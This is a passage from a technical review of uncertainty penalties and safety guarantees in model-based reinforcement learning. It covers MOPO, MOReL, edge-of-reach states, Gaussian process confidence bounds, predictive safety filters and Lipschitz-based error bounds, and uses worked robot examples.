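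One result suggests that the effect can be small. Kidambi and colleagues compared the returns of MOReL's policies in the penalised model with their returns in the simulator as the policies improved on four simulated robots. If the policies had been exploiting large errors that disagreement missed, the predicted return would have substantially exceeded the real one, but it never did. However, the recordings contained a million steps from a partly trained policy, so the model had plenty of data on competent movement. Penalties for halting also lower the predicted return, which could hide some overestimation.

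### Penalised policies often do better

Penalties improve policies on at least some tasks. *MOPO* tested the same algorithm with different penalties on two ordinary datasets and on two tasks that required new behaviour. In one, the recordings showed a half-cheetah running, but the new reward was for jumping. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had run straight ahead in the recordings and now had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns over six training runs.

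| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

On the ordinary half-cheetah data, the penalty hardly changed the average return but made results more consistent between runs. It helped most where the policy had to leave the training data. The size of the gain on the jumping task is uncertain because the returns without a penalty varied greatly. MBPO, the method MOPO builds on, also has no penalty and averaged 2,971 on that task over three runs.

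The penalty in the last row uses the simulator to measure the model's error, which no real agent could do. It raised the return by 9% on the ordinary half-cheetah data and did slightly worse than the predicted standard deviation on the jumping task. So a perfect signal of one-step error helped little more than a rough one. Either the rough signals were already good enough, or the penalty also helps for some reason other than model error.

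MOReL's halting rule made learning stable and almost monotonic. Kidambi and colleagues found that without it, policies trained in the learned model were often as good as those from the best model-free methods, but performance on hopper, half-cheetah and walker could quickly get worse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. They attribute the decline to overexploitation of the model.

### A perfect model that ruins the policy

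If penalties help only by steering the policy away from model errors, a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator. They kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts from recorded states. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty based on uncertainty becomes zero.

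The table gives average scores over three D4RL datasets per robot. MOBILE was the strongest earlier method with an uncertainty penalty. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL (reach-aware value learning) instead.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
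| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With perfect dynamics, the penalised method's scores collapsed on walker and on two of the three hopper datasets. Scores on half-cheetah fell much less, and did not fall at all on one dataset, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for that robot.

The cause is the way the agent learns $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of future reward. Each update moves the estimate towards

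$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

This target uses the value at $s'$, but the update changes only the value at $s$. Suppose the hospital robot has recordings only from the west wing, and an imagined rollout takes all five of its steps to reach the door to the east wing. Rollouts can then end at the door but never continue from it, so training uses the door's value to update the step before it but never updates the door's value itself. If the network overestimates that value, the policy learns to head for the door, and no imagined experience can correct the estimate, however accurate the dynamics model is. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states.

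The researchers reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world where each action moves the agent by a known amount. Rollouts lasted 10 steps, while real episodes lasted 30. The policy improved at first, then aimed for states with overestimated values, and eventually ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The problem disappeared when the researchers supplied correct values at the edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states in training. This is another case of the selection effect, except that the policy exploits errors in the value function instead of the dynamics model.

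There is also evidence of this from a learned model on D4RL, where the value estimates exploded without a penalty. Exaggerated rewards in the model would have had to be around $10^8$ to explain this, but the rewards the agent collected stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

Uncertainty penalties can prevent this collapse by accident. Disagreement tends to be higher far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states are also more likely to lie. RAVL addresses these states directly. It trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate in the target:

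$$r+\gamma\min_i Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

This method still uses an ensemble, but its members are value functions. In the two-dimensional world, they disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

With a learned model, RAVL scored about as well as the penalised method. Its average over the nine datasets rose only from 93.8 to 96.0 with the true dynamics, so model error probably lowers scores only slightly on these datasets. Sims and colleagues say the learned models for these datasets are highly accurate, and that model error and edge-of-reach states may both matter in other environments.

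A better policy score is thus weak evidence that a penalty detects model error. The policy may score better mostly because the penalty keeps it close to the data, and any penalty that grows with distance from the data could do that. The same doubt applies to the higher scores Qiao and colleagues obtained by substituting SUMO into existing methods, but not to their direct measurements of error.

The result applies to methods that combine short rollouts with learned values. A planner that only sums predicted rewards over its horizon has no learned values to overestimate.

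### How much caution is worth having?

Short rollouts are a form of caution because they give model errors less time to grow, but they leave more states at the edge of reach. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the MOReL paper's claim that the method doesn't need severely truncated rollouts, since its halting rule ends them where disagreement is high. The result of the experiment by Sims and colleagues may therefore not apply to MOReL. With true dynamics and full-length episodes, MOReL would be ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator, which doesn't have the edge-of-reach problem.

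Li, Krause and Hutter kept the disagreement penalty in their 100-step rollouts, so their results support using longer rollouts with the penalty, but not removing it.

The argument against strong penalties is that they can make the agent give up good options. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their rule can flag states where the model is accurate, because it allows only states where the agent has grounds for confidence. An agent limited to recorded data can't discover this by trying such a state, as an agent that collects new data could, so it will keep avoiding the state even if it offers a good shortcut.

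Lin and colleagues (2026) object in particular to planning for the worst model in the ensemble, which they describe as over-conservative. Their method, PhyB, computes the value $q_i$ that each model predicts for the next state, keeps the $k$ lowest, and averages them with weights

$$\alpha_i\propto\exp(-q_i/\beta).$$

Suppose five models predict values of 10, 9, 8, 5 and 2. The plain average is 6.8 and the worst case is 2. With $k=3$ and $\beta=3$, PhyB gives 3.3. Increasing $k$ makes the estimate less pessimistic.

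PhyB also penalises only disagreement that affects the predicted value. If the models disagree about the angle at which the robot will stop, but every angle is equally good for the task, PhyB subtracts nothing, while a penalty on the spread of the predicted states would still apply. PhyB is still pessimistic, however, and it can't correct an error that all the models share. In the ramp example, the lowest predicted value would be as wrong as the others.

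An agent that can still collect data has another option. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, use disagreement as a penalty in imagination and as a bonus in the real environment. Before each action, their planner simulates several steps ahead for a set of candidate actions. It then chooses the action with the highest

$$\sum_t \big(r_t+\alpha\,u_t\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is negative for imagined rollouts and positive for real ones. The agent thus learns from predictions on which the ensemble agrees, while it collects data where the ensemble disagrees and the predicted reward is high. Adding this to existing methods improved performance by 16.9% and 32.8% on two sets of tasks with physical states, and by 9.6% on tasks with images. These gains combine the effects of the penalty and the bonus.

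The bonus can also reveal some false shortcuts. If the robot tries the fast corner, its model will improve there. But the bonus won't lead it to the ramp, because the ensemble members agree about it. The robot will discover the model's error there only if it takes the ramp for another reason, such as the high reward its model predicts. Finding errors by trial may be acceptable for a robot that can survive a few crashes in a padded test hall.

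### A predictable crash

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found a case in which penalising disagreement seemed to make a robot less safe. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in an arena 10 metres square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It could not observe its full state, only noisy distance readings from a lidar (a laser scanner), its own velocities and the direction and distance of the goal. At each step, the planner simulated 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost:

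$$\text{final distance to the goal}+\text{a small cost for large actions}+\lambda\times\text{risk}.$$

Wang tested four definitions of risk on the same 200 episodes: disagreement among three ensemble members, lidar-based closeness to the nearest obstacle along the predicted path, the predicted time until the robot came too close to an obstacle, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

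| Weight $\lambda$ | Disagreement | Nearest obstacle | Time to collision | Learned collision predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| 5 | 34% | 1% | 11% | 14% |

Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang explains that once the robot has observed a moving obstacle, its movement is predictable, so disagreement near it is low. In open areas with little data, disagreement could be high even though there were no obstacles to hit. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow passages.

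This is a failure to measure danger, which is different from failing to measure model error. If the hospital robot has driven into the same wall a hundred times, its ensemble members will correctly agree that it is about to do so again. Closeness to an obstacle does not indicate whether the prediction is accurate, so even a perfect signal of model error could have correlated weakly with closeness.

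The planner's cost also had no collision term when $\lambda$ was zero, so the disagreement penalty substituted for one. In MOPO and MOReL, by contrast, the penalty supplements a reward that already covers what matters for the task. A fairer test would add the disagreement penalty to a planner that already avoids predicted collisions, and check whether it prevents collisions the model fails to predict.

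The best alternative to disagreement was the distance to the nearest obstacle. Its area under the ROC curve for detecting collisions was 1.00, compared with 0.97 for the learned predictor and 0.60 for disagreement. That distance almost defines a collision, because the simulator counts one whenever the robot comes within 5 cm of an obstacle. The learned predictor is therefore a more informative comparison, although it needs examples of past collisions, which a hospital would rather not collect.

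The increase from 26% to 34% is uncertain. If the 200 episodes per setting were independent, it would be about 1.75 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The episodes were paired, which could make the comparison more precise, but Wang reports a significance test only for disagreement against the learned predictor. The 26% baseline also matches none of the four models in the study's main comparison, which had collision rates of 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. Disagreement clearly failed to reduce collisions in this study, while the other three signals reduced them a lot.

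These findings all come from one partly observed environment. Wang says that disagreement penalties work better when the robot observes its full state and the dynamics are smooth, which fits the results on D4RL.

Wang recommends measuring how well a signal predicts the actual harm on held-out data before using it as a risk penalty, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3 or the area under the ROC curve is below 0.65. Disagreement would have failed both tests here. The check takes little effort and would catch a signal that measures the wrong thing, but a signal can pass it and still fail on the plans that a penalised planner selects. Wang also suggests measuring the area under the curve again while the robot is operating, which would test the signal on those plans.

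## What would a safety guarantee require of the signal?

A signal passes Wang's check if it predicts harm well on average over held-out data. A safety guarantee has to hold for the particular plan an optimiser picks, even if the optimiser picks it because of a model error. Several theorems derive such a guarantee from an uncertainty signal, but each assumes some relation between the signal and the model's error.

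### From one-step errors to the return

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next state, the total variation distance from the earlier sections is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ can be any event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If a quantity always lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$, its expected values under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $V_{\max}D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. This turns an error in the dynamics into a limit on the error in the return.

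Let $V(s)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect in the real environment from state $s$. The model's error at one state and action changes the expected value of the next state by

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')].$$

Write $\hat\eta[\pi]$ for the policy's return in the model. The return-difference lemma, which *MOPO* adapts from earlier work, is

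$$\hat\eta[\pi]-\eta[\pi]=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The proof replaces the real environment with the model one step at a time. Let $W_j$ be the expected return if the model generates the first $j$ transitions and the real environment generates the rest. Then $W_0=\eta[\pi]$ and $W_\infty=\hat\eta[\pi]$, so the differences $W_{j+1}-W_j$ add up to the left-hand side. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in what generates the transition out of $s_j$. In both, the model generates the earlier transitions and the real environment generates the later ones, so the expected return from the next state $s'$ is $V(s')$. Their difference is therefore $\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb E[G(s_j,a_j)]$.

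The lemma is an exact identity, and it needs no separate term for compounding error because $V$ already includes the later consequences of each mistake. It also involves only states the policy visits inside the model, so the agent can simulate them. But $G$ depends on $V$ and $p$, which the agent doesn't know.

### MOPO's lower bound

If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then $V$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and so

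$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

The premise comes next. *MOPO* assumes that the signal $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as this distance at every state and action, and calls such a signal an admissible error estimator. With $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the lemma then gives

$$\eta[\pi]\ \ge\ \hat\eta[\pi]-\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi),\qquad \epsilon_u(\pi)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[u(s_t,a_t)].$$

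The right-hand side is the penalised return, so every policy earns at least that much in reality. (If rewards can also be negative, the constant doubles. MOPO misses this factor because it treats two common definitions of total variation as equal.)

The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return also compares well with any other policy $\pi$:

$$\eta[\hat\pi]\ge\hat\eta[\hat\pi]-\lambda\epsilon_u(\hat\pi)\ge\hat\eta[\pi]-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\ge\eta[\pi]-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

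The first step uses the lower bound, the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises the penalised return, and the third applies the lemma in the other direction. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where $u$ is small.

To see what one bad region does, suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the hospital robot earns up to 1 per step, but nothing after a crash. Then $\lambda=9$. The robot's usual route earns 0.9 per step. A faster route earns 1 per step, but the sixth action takes the robot down a ramp. The model predicts that the robot will get down safely, but it will certainly crash, so the total variation distance there is 1. The model is exact everywhere else.

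| Route | Signal on the ramp | Return in the model | Penalised return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | none needed | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Ramp | 1 (correct) | 10.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Ramp | 0.05 (too small) | 10.0 | 9.7 | 4.7 |

With the correct signal, the bound is exact and the robot takes its usual route. If the ensemble members agree on the ramp and the signal is only 0.05, the supposed lower bound is more than twice the real return, and the robot takes the ramp even though the signal is right at every other state and action. Raising $\lambda$ from 9 to 180 would restore the bound on the ramp. But if $u$ were 0.01 along the usual route, the larger $\lambda$ would subtract 18 there, more than the highest possible return.

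Even a valid bound can be too loose to use. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a signal of 0.01 everywhere, the penalty adds up to 99, while the maximum possible return is 100. In a noiseless simulator, the total variation distance between a Gaussian prediction and the true outcome is always 1, no matter how accurate the mean is, because the true distribution puts all its probability on a single point.

*MOPO* offers a second version that measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which for deterministic dynamics is the distance between the predicted and the real next state. This version assumes that the value function changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, which MOPO describes as generally impossible to verify in its setting. $L_v$ would be very large at the top of a staircase, where a small change in position can greatly change the value.

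The penalty MOPO actually uses, the largest predicted standard deviation, may not satisfy either version of the premise. The paper acknowledges that this estimator lacks theoretical guarantees. Tennenholtz and Mannor start from the same premise but use their nearest-neighbour distance as $u$. This distance limits the error only under a further assumption about how quickly the true dynamics can change.

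### A bound that holds at every input

For Gaussian process models, a theorem provides the missing upper bound. Let $x$ again be the state and action together, and let $f(x)$ be the true average of one variable in the next state. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. An engineer specifies it with a prior mean, which is a first guess at $f$, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Conditioning on the recorded transitions gives a new mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that is small near the data.

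Each kernel comes with a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, built from weighted sums of the kernel centred on different inputs. The norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$ measures how large and abrupt a function in this space is. It limits how much the function can change between two inputs:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\lVert f\rVert_k\sqrt{k(x,x)-2k(x,x')+k(x',x')}.$$

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a confidence bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017. It assumes Gaussian noise and a known number $B$ such that the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean has norm at most $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

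$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for all }x,\qquad \beta=B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma+1+\ln(d/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of state variables, and $\Gamma$ is the most information about the function that any set of as many observations as the agent has made so far could provide. The bound holds at every input at once and continues to hold as the agent collects more data.

This makes safe learning possible, at least in principle. With high probability, the true dynamics stay within $\beta\sigma(x)$ of $\mu(x)$ everywhere, so a plan that is safe under all dynamics within that bound is safe in reality. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combined this idea with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls as a system settles. They certified a region in which the function falls even under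 the worst dynamics within that bound, collected data there, and expanded the region as $\sigma$ shrank.

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) uses the same set of plausible dynamics for exploration, so the same inequality can support optimism as well as caution. Its planner assumes the most favourable dynamics in the set. If these are wrong, the agent gains data where its model was uncertain.

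### What if the norm bound is a guess?

An engineer can't determine $B$ from the data, so suppose she guesses $B=2$. If the prior standard deviation of a stopping distance is 10 cm, $\Gamma=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, then $\beta=7.3$. Far from the data, where $\sigma$ is still 10 cm, the error bound is 73 cm.

Suppose the true stopping distance matches the prior mean except in a narrow range of speeds and loads, where it is up to 1 m longer. Reaching 1 m with this kernel requires a norm of at least 10, so the guess was too low and the bound fails. If every recorded stop lies well outside that range, the records will agree with the model and the engineer will see no sign of the mistake. With $B=20$, the bound would hold, but at 2.5 m it might prevent the robot from ever finding an approach to the stairs that it could certify.

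If the kernel is wrong, there may be no valid value of $B$. A continuous kernel's space contains only continuous functions, as the inequality above shows. The true dynamics can jump at the docking latch, which puts them outside that space, so increasing $B$ doesn't help.

### Calibration at every state

Researchers who use neural ensembles often assume the inequality $|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\sigma(x)$ without proving it, by assuming that the model is "well calibrated". Berkenkamp et al. and Curi et al. both state the inequality as an assumption and point to Gaussian processes as a case where it can be proved. Curi et al. then ran their experiments with neural ensembles. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* makes the same assumption.

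This condition is much stronger than the average calibration that Malik and colleagues measured. A 90% interval that fails in one case in ten satisfies their definition, but a single failure at a state the robot can reach invalidates a safety proof. Because both conditions are called calibration, it is easy to mistake a good calibration curve for evidence of the stronger one.

### Enforcing safety on sampled dynamics

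Checking a policy against every plausible dynamics function is usually impossible, so Vignola and colleagues draw $M$ functions from the Gaussian process prior and require the policy to be safe under each. If at least one of these functions is close enough to the true dynamics, a small extra margin makes the policy safe there too.

The margin comes from a version of the return-difference lemma for episodes of $T$ steps and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. When two models' mean predictions differ by a distance $\Delta$, noise makes their outcomes overlap, so the expected value of what follows differs by at most a multiple of $\Delta/\sigma_w$. If a sampled function is within $\zeta$ of the truth in all $d$ state variables, the expected costs differ by at most

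$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt d\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step. This grows with $T^2$, whereas bounds based on the sensitivity of the dynamics can grow exponentially. Vignola and colleagues prove that if the policy keeps the expected cost below the limit minus $\Delta_\zeta$ under every sampled function, its real expected cost stays below the limit throughout learning, with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

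Besides the known $B$, the theorem requires at least one policy that is safe under every dynamics function the prior allows. A larger $B$ makes the assumption about $B$ easier to satisfy but makes it less likely that such a policy exists. The guarantee covers only the expected total cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit.

The proof requires many sampled functions, one of which must be extremely close to the true dynamics. For a task with 100 steps, costs between 0 and 1, four state variables and noise of 1 cm, keeping the margin below 1 unit of cost requires one sampled function to match the true dynamics to within half a micrometre. The number of samples also rises steeply with $B$. With $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires at least 8,900 functions before accounting for how close one of them must be. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments.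 They acknowledge that the required number can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

The main experiments also drew each transition independently, which the proof doesn't cover, and penalized violations instead of enforcing the limits exactly. On two simulated tasks, each with five training runs, the method stayed within the limits, while a version that checked only the mean prediction exceeded them. In a separate comparison, the sampling scheme closest to the theory also had no observed violations.

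For a remote-controlled race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five networks. They state that this version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it. The model's input had 45 dimensions, and training began with 25,000 real transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy. Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, the average measured cost stayed within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres used as obstacles.

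### A safety filter built on an ensemble

A guarantee may need a weaker premise if the agent uses the model in only part of the state space. In their position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues bound return overestimation using the largest total variation distance in the region where the agent uses the model. However, they select that region by low epistemic uncertainty, assuming that the model has enough capacity, so the guarantee still requires low disagreement to imply low error.

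*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a safety filter built on this idea. A predictive safety filter checks each action a learning agent proposes. It looks for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, that stays within the safety limits, and that ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. It then executes that first action.

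UPSi's plan has to be safe for every possible sequence of noise. The filter therefore surrounds the predicted path with a tube, a sequence of ellipsoids meant to contain every state the robot could reach. The tube's width depends on the predicted noise, with an extra allowance for the error from treating the dynamics as locally linear.

Disagreement determines where the filter may use the model. For a single variable, UPSi computes

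$$g=\frac{\text{aleatoric variance}}{\text{aleatoric variance}+\text{variance of the means}}$$

and requires $g\ge\xi$ throughout the tube. In the earlier corridor example, $g$ is 0.82 on the familiar stretch and 0.18 on the fast corner, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the corner.

The theorem is that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. It assumes that the true noise is bounded, that the dynamics are smooth with known constants, and that, wherever $g$ is high enough, the model's predicted noise is not too small and its mean is unbiased, which rules out shared bias by assumption.

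In the earlier ramp example, three members predicted that the robot would roll 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 m, but it rolled 3.0 m. If each also predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, then $g=0.93$ and the filter accepts the prediction. A tube that extends three standard deviations on each side of the mean runs from 1.1 to 2.9 m, which excludes the real outcome. The tube has no separate allowance for error in the mean, because disagreement only affects whether the model is used.

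Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues tested the theorem by running a simulated cart and pole 100,000 times, and the tube contained the outcomes. But they assumed that the required constants were known and that the model was in its region of certainty. The test therefore supports the tube calculation but not the use of disagreement to identify where the mean is right.

The UPSi training experiments, on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a simulated drone, used a simplified tube and let the filter violate its constraints with a penalty. According to the paper, these simplifications break the formal guarantees. UPSi still had substantially fewer safety violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter, with similar returns. These results are evidence that the method helps, but not that the theorem's premise holds.

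A method can be useful without a formal guarantee. In their position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR, which learns a safety filter from imagined rollouts, reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that limit only the expected cost.

### Why ranking errors well is not enough

A signal can satisfy MOPO's premise without distinguishing states where the model is accurate from states where it isn't. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so $u=1$ at every state is a valid upper bound on the model's error. In the ramp example, this signal would subtract 90 from the return of every policy, giving a lower bound of −80 for a route that looks perfect. The bound is correct, but it doesn't help the robot choose a route because every route gets the same penalty. A useful guarantee needs a signal that is never smaller than the model's error and not much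 larger.

Even if disagreement ranks states well by model error, the ranking doesn't give the multiplier needed to turn disagreement into an upper bound on error. Suppose a robot can reach 10,000 states, and the error is at most three times the disagreement at all of them except one, on a ramp, where it is twelve times the disagreement. A multiplier of 3 gives a bound that fails on the ramp. A multiplier of 12 gives a bound that holds at every state, but makes the safety margin four times as wide everywhere. An engineer who has never tested the ramp can't know that 12 is needed.

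For one fixed policy, the return-difference lemma doesn't require the signal to be an upper bound on model error at every state. The signal can underestimate the error at some states and overestimate it at others, provided its total over the policy's visits is large enough. An optimiser undermines that compensation by choosing policies that visit states where the signal is too small. A tube allows no such compensation, because the robot could fall at a single reachable state outside it. The simple way to cover every candidate plan is therefore to require an upper bound at every state that any of those plans could reach.

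These theorems also assume that the dynamics stay the same. In the loading bay example, a Gaussian process trained on hundreds of dry pushes might have $\sigma=0.01$ m/s and $\beta=7.3$, which limits the error in its mean to 0.07 m/s. After the bay freezes, the mean is off by 0.4 m/s, even though the bound may still be correct for the dry bay.

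## Can those requirements be met for a neural network model?

Training data alone can't prove that a neural network is accurate far from that data, though it may well be. A useful error bound there also requires an assumption about the environment. Several such assumptions are possible, and they differ in how restrictive they are and how far an engineer can check them.

### Two environments with the same data

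Suppose two hospitals are identical everywhere the robot has driven, and each has a ramp the robot has never used. With its motors off, the robot would roll 2 m down the ramp in hospital A and 3 m in hospital B. The recordings are the same in both, so any training method produces the same model, disagreement, density estimate and error bound for the ramp. If the model predicts 2 m, the bound has to be at least 1 m to hold in hospital B, so it is also at least 1 m in hospital A, where the prediction is correct.

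A different prediction wouldn't avoid the problem. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the true outcomes, a distance $D$ apart, and let $\mu$ be the prediction. By the triangle inequality,

$$D\le\lVert\mu-f_A\rVert+\lVert\mu-f_B\rVert,$$

so at least one of the two errors is $D/2$ or more, and a bound that holds in both environments can't be smaller than that. If we assume nothing about the dynamics, $D$ can be as large as the state space. More recordings from other places don't reduce it, and neither does a larger ensemble.

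The same argument applies to the total variation distance in MOPO's theorem. If the two environments have no outcome in common on the ramp, a valid signal there must be at least 0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of up to 1 per step, the penalty for one early visit to the ramp is then about 50, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, apply similar reasoning to detectors. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, unless one restricts the possibilities. To get a smaller bound, an engineer has to rule out some of these possibilities by assumption.

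### Assuming that the dynamics are smooth

One option is to assume that nearby states and actions have similar outcomes. In the distance bound from the discussion of data density, the error is at most the error at the nearest recorded point plus a combined Lipschitz constant times the distance to that point. With an error of 0.01 at the nearest point, a combined constant of 5 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is

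$$0.01+5\times0.1=0.51 .$$

Almost all of it comes from the distance, so fitting the recorded data better would hardly help.

The combined constant adds the model's sensitivity $L_\theta$ to the environment's sensitivity $L_p$. The engineer can in principle bound $L_\theta$ from the network's weights, though such bounds are often loose or require a lot of computation. $L_p$, however, is a property of the environment. Suppose both are 2.5 and the recorded outcomes nearby are all alike. The true outcome 0.1 away could then be 0.25 higher or lower, so by the two-environments argument no valid bound can be below 0.25. A better proof could therefore reduce the bound of 0.51 by about half at most.

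*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger assumption and gets much smaller bounds. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the error, $f-g$, where $f$ is the true dynamics and $g$ the model. If both functions rise steeply in the same way, their difference can be almost flat. With a constant of 0.2 for the error, the bound in the example falls from 0.51 to 0.03.

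This also changes how much data the engineer needs. Suppose the bound must be at most 0.05. With a constant of 5, every point has to lie within 0.008 of a recorded one, and covering a six-dimensional unit cube that densely would take a grid of about 13 trillion points. With a constant of 0.2, the distance can be 0.2, and about 100,000 points are enough.

Knuth and colleagues call the region where they use the model the trusted domain. It consists of balls of radius $r$ around training points, leaving out points where the model fits badly. Inside it, the error is at most

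$$\epsilon=L_{f-g}\,b+e,$$

where $b$ is the largest distance from any point in the domain to a training point and $e$ is the largest training error. The planner keeps every predicted step at least $\epsilon$ away from the edge of the domain, so the real system stays inside too. Their method requires $L_{f-g}<1$, because the balls can then be made larger than the error.

They keep error from compounding by correcting it at every step. Before accepting a plan, the planner checks whether some command can bring the model back onto the planned path from anywhere within $\epsilon$ of it. If so, the real system stays within $\epsilon$ of the path however long the plan is. The check needs at least as many independent controls as state variables. A robot arm with velocity control meets this condition, but the hospital robot doesn't, because it has only two wheel commands and its state consists of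 position, heading and wheel speeds.

In a two-dimensional simulation with 9,000 training points, the guaranteed bound on tracking error was 0.215, and the worst error over 70 routes was 0.199. A planner that used the same kind of model without the checks produced errors of up to 15. For a simulated quadrotor with six controls and 9 million training points, the bound was 0.134 and the worst error was around 0.01. None of 500 plans around obstacles led to a collision.

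### Estimating the constant

The guarantee depends on the constant $L_{f-g}$, which Knuth and colleagues estimate from extra samples. For many pairs of points, they divide the difference in error by the distance between the points, and they keep the largest of these slopes from each batch of pairs. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three known shapes as the batches grow. One of the shapes, the reverse Weibull, has an upper limit, which in this case is $L_{f-g}$. They fit a reverse Weibull to the maxima, test whether the fit is plausible, and add a margin to the estimated limit for the uncertainty of the fit.

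In the two-dimensional example, the margin was only 0.0007 on an estimate of 0.117. It covers the uncertainty of the fit, but not a steep region that the samples missed. Suppose the docking latch affects one millionth of the domain, and the engineer samples 20,000 points. There is a 98% chance that none of them falls in that region. The slopes will then look harmless, the fit will pass its test, and the estimate will be far too low. This is the two-environments problem again, since an environment without the latch would have produced the same samples.

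The stated confidence is weaker than it sounds. The method estimates three constants, each with a nominal 97.5% probability of being high enough, which gives about 93% for all three. Knuth and colleagues say this probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. It also requires deterministic dynamics and independent samples from the whole domain. Such samples are easy to collect in a simulator, but a real robot would have to start from arbitrary states, including dangerous ones.

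Physics can sometimes provide a limit that sampling can't. If the robot's tyres and motors can't change its speed by more than 2 m/s², its speed a tenth of a second from now will be within 0.2 m/s of its current speed on any floor, unless it hits something. This limit holds in both hospitals without any data. But it soon becomes too loose for planning, because after 1.5 seconds the robot could be more than 2 m ahead of or behind where constant speed would have taken it.

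### Calibrating on held-out errors

Split conformal prediction doesn't assume smoothness. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, describe the method under its other name, inductive conformal prediction. An engineer trains the model on one part of the data and measures its errors $e_1,\dots,e_n$ on the rest. The assumption is that these errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ values is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank, so

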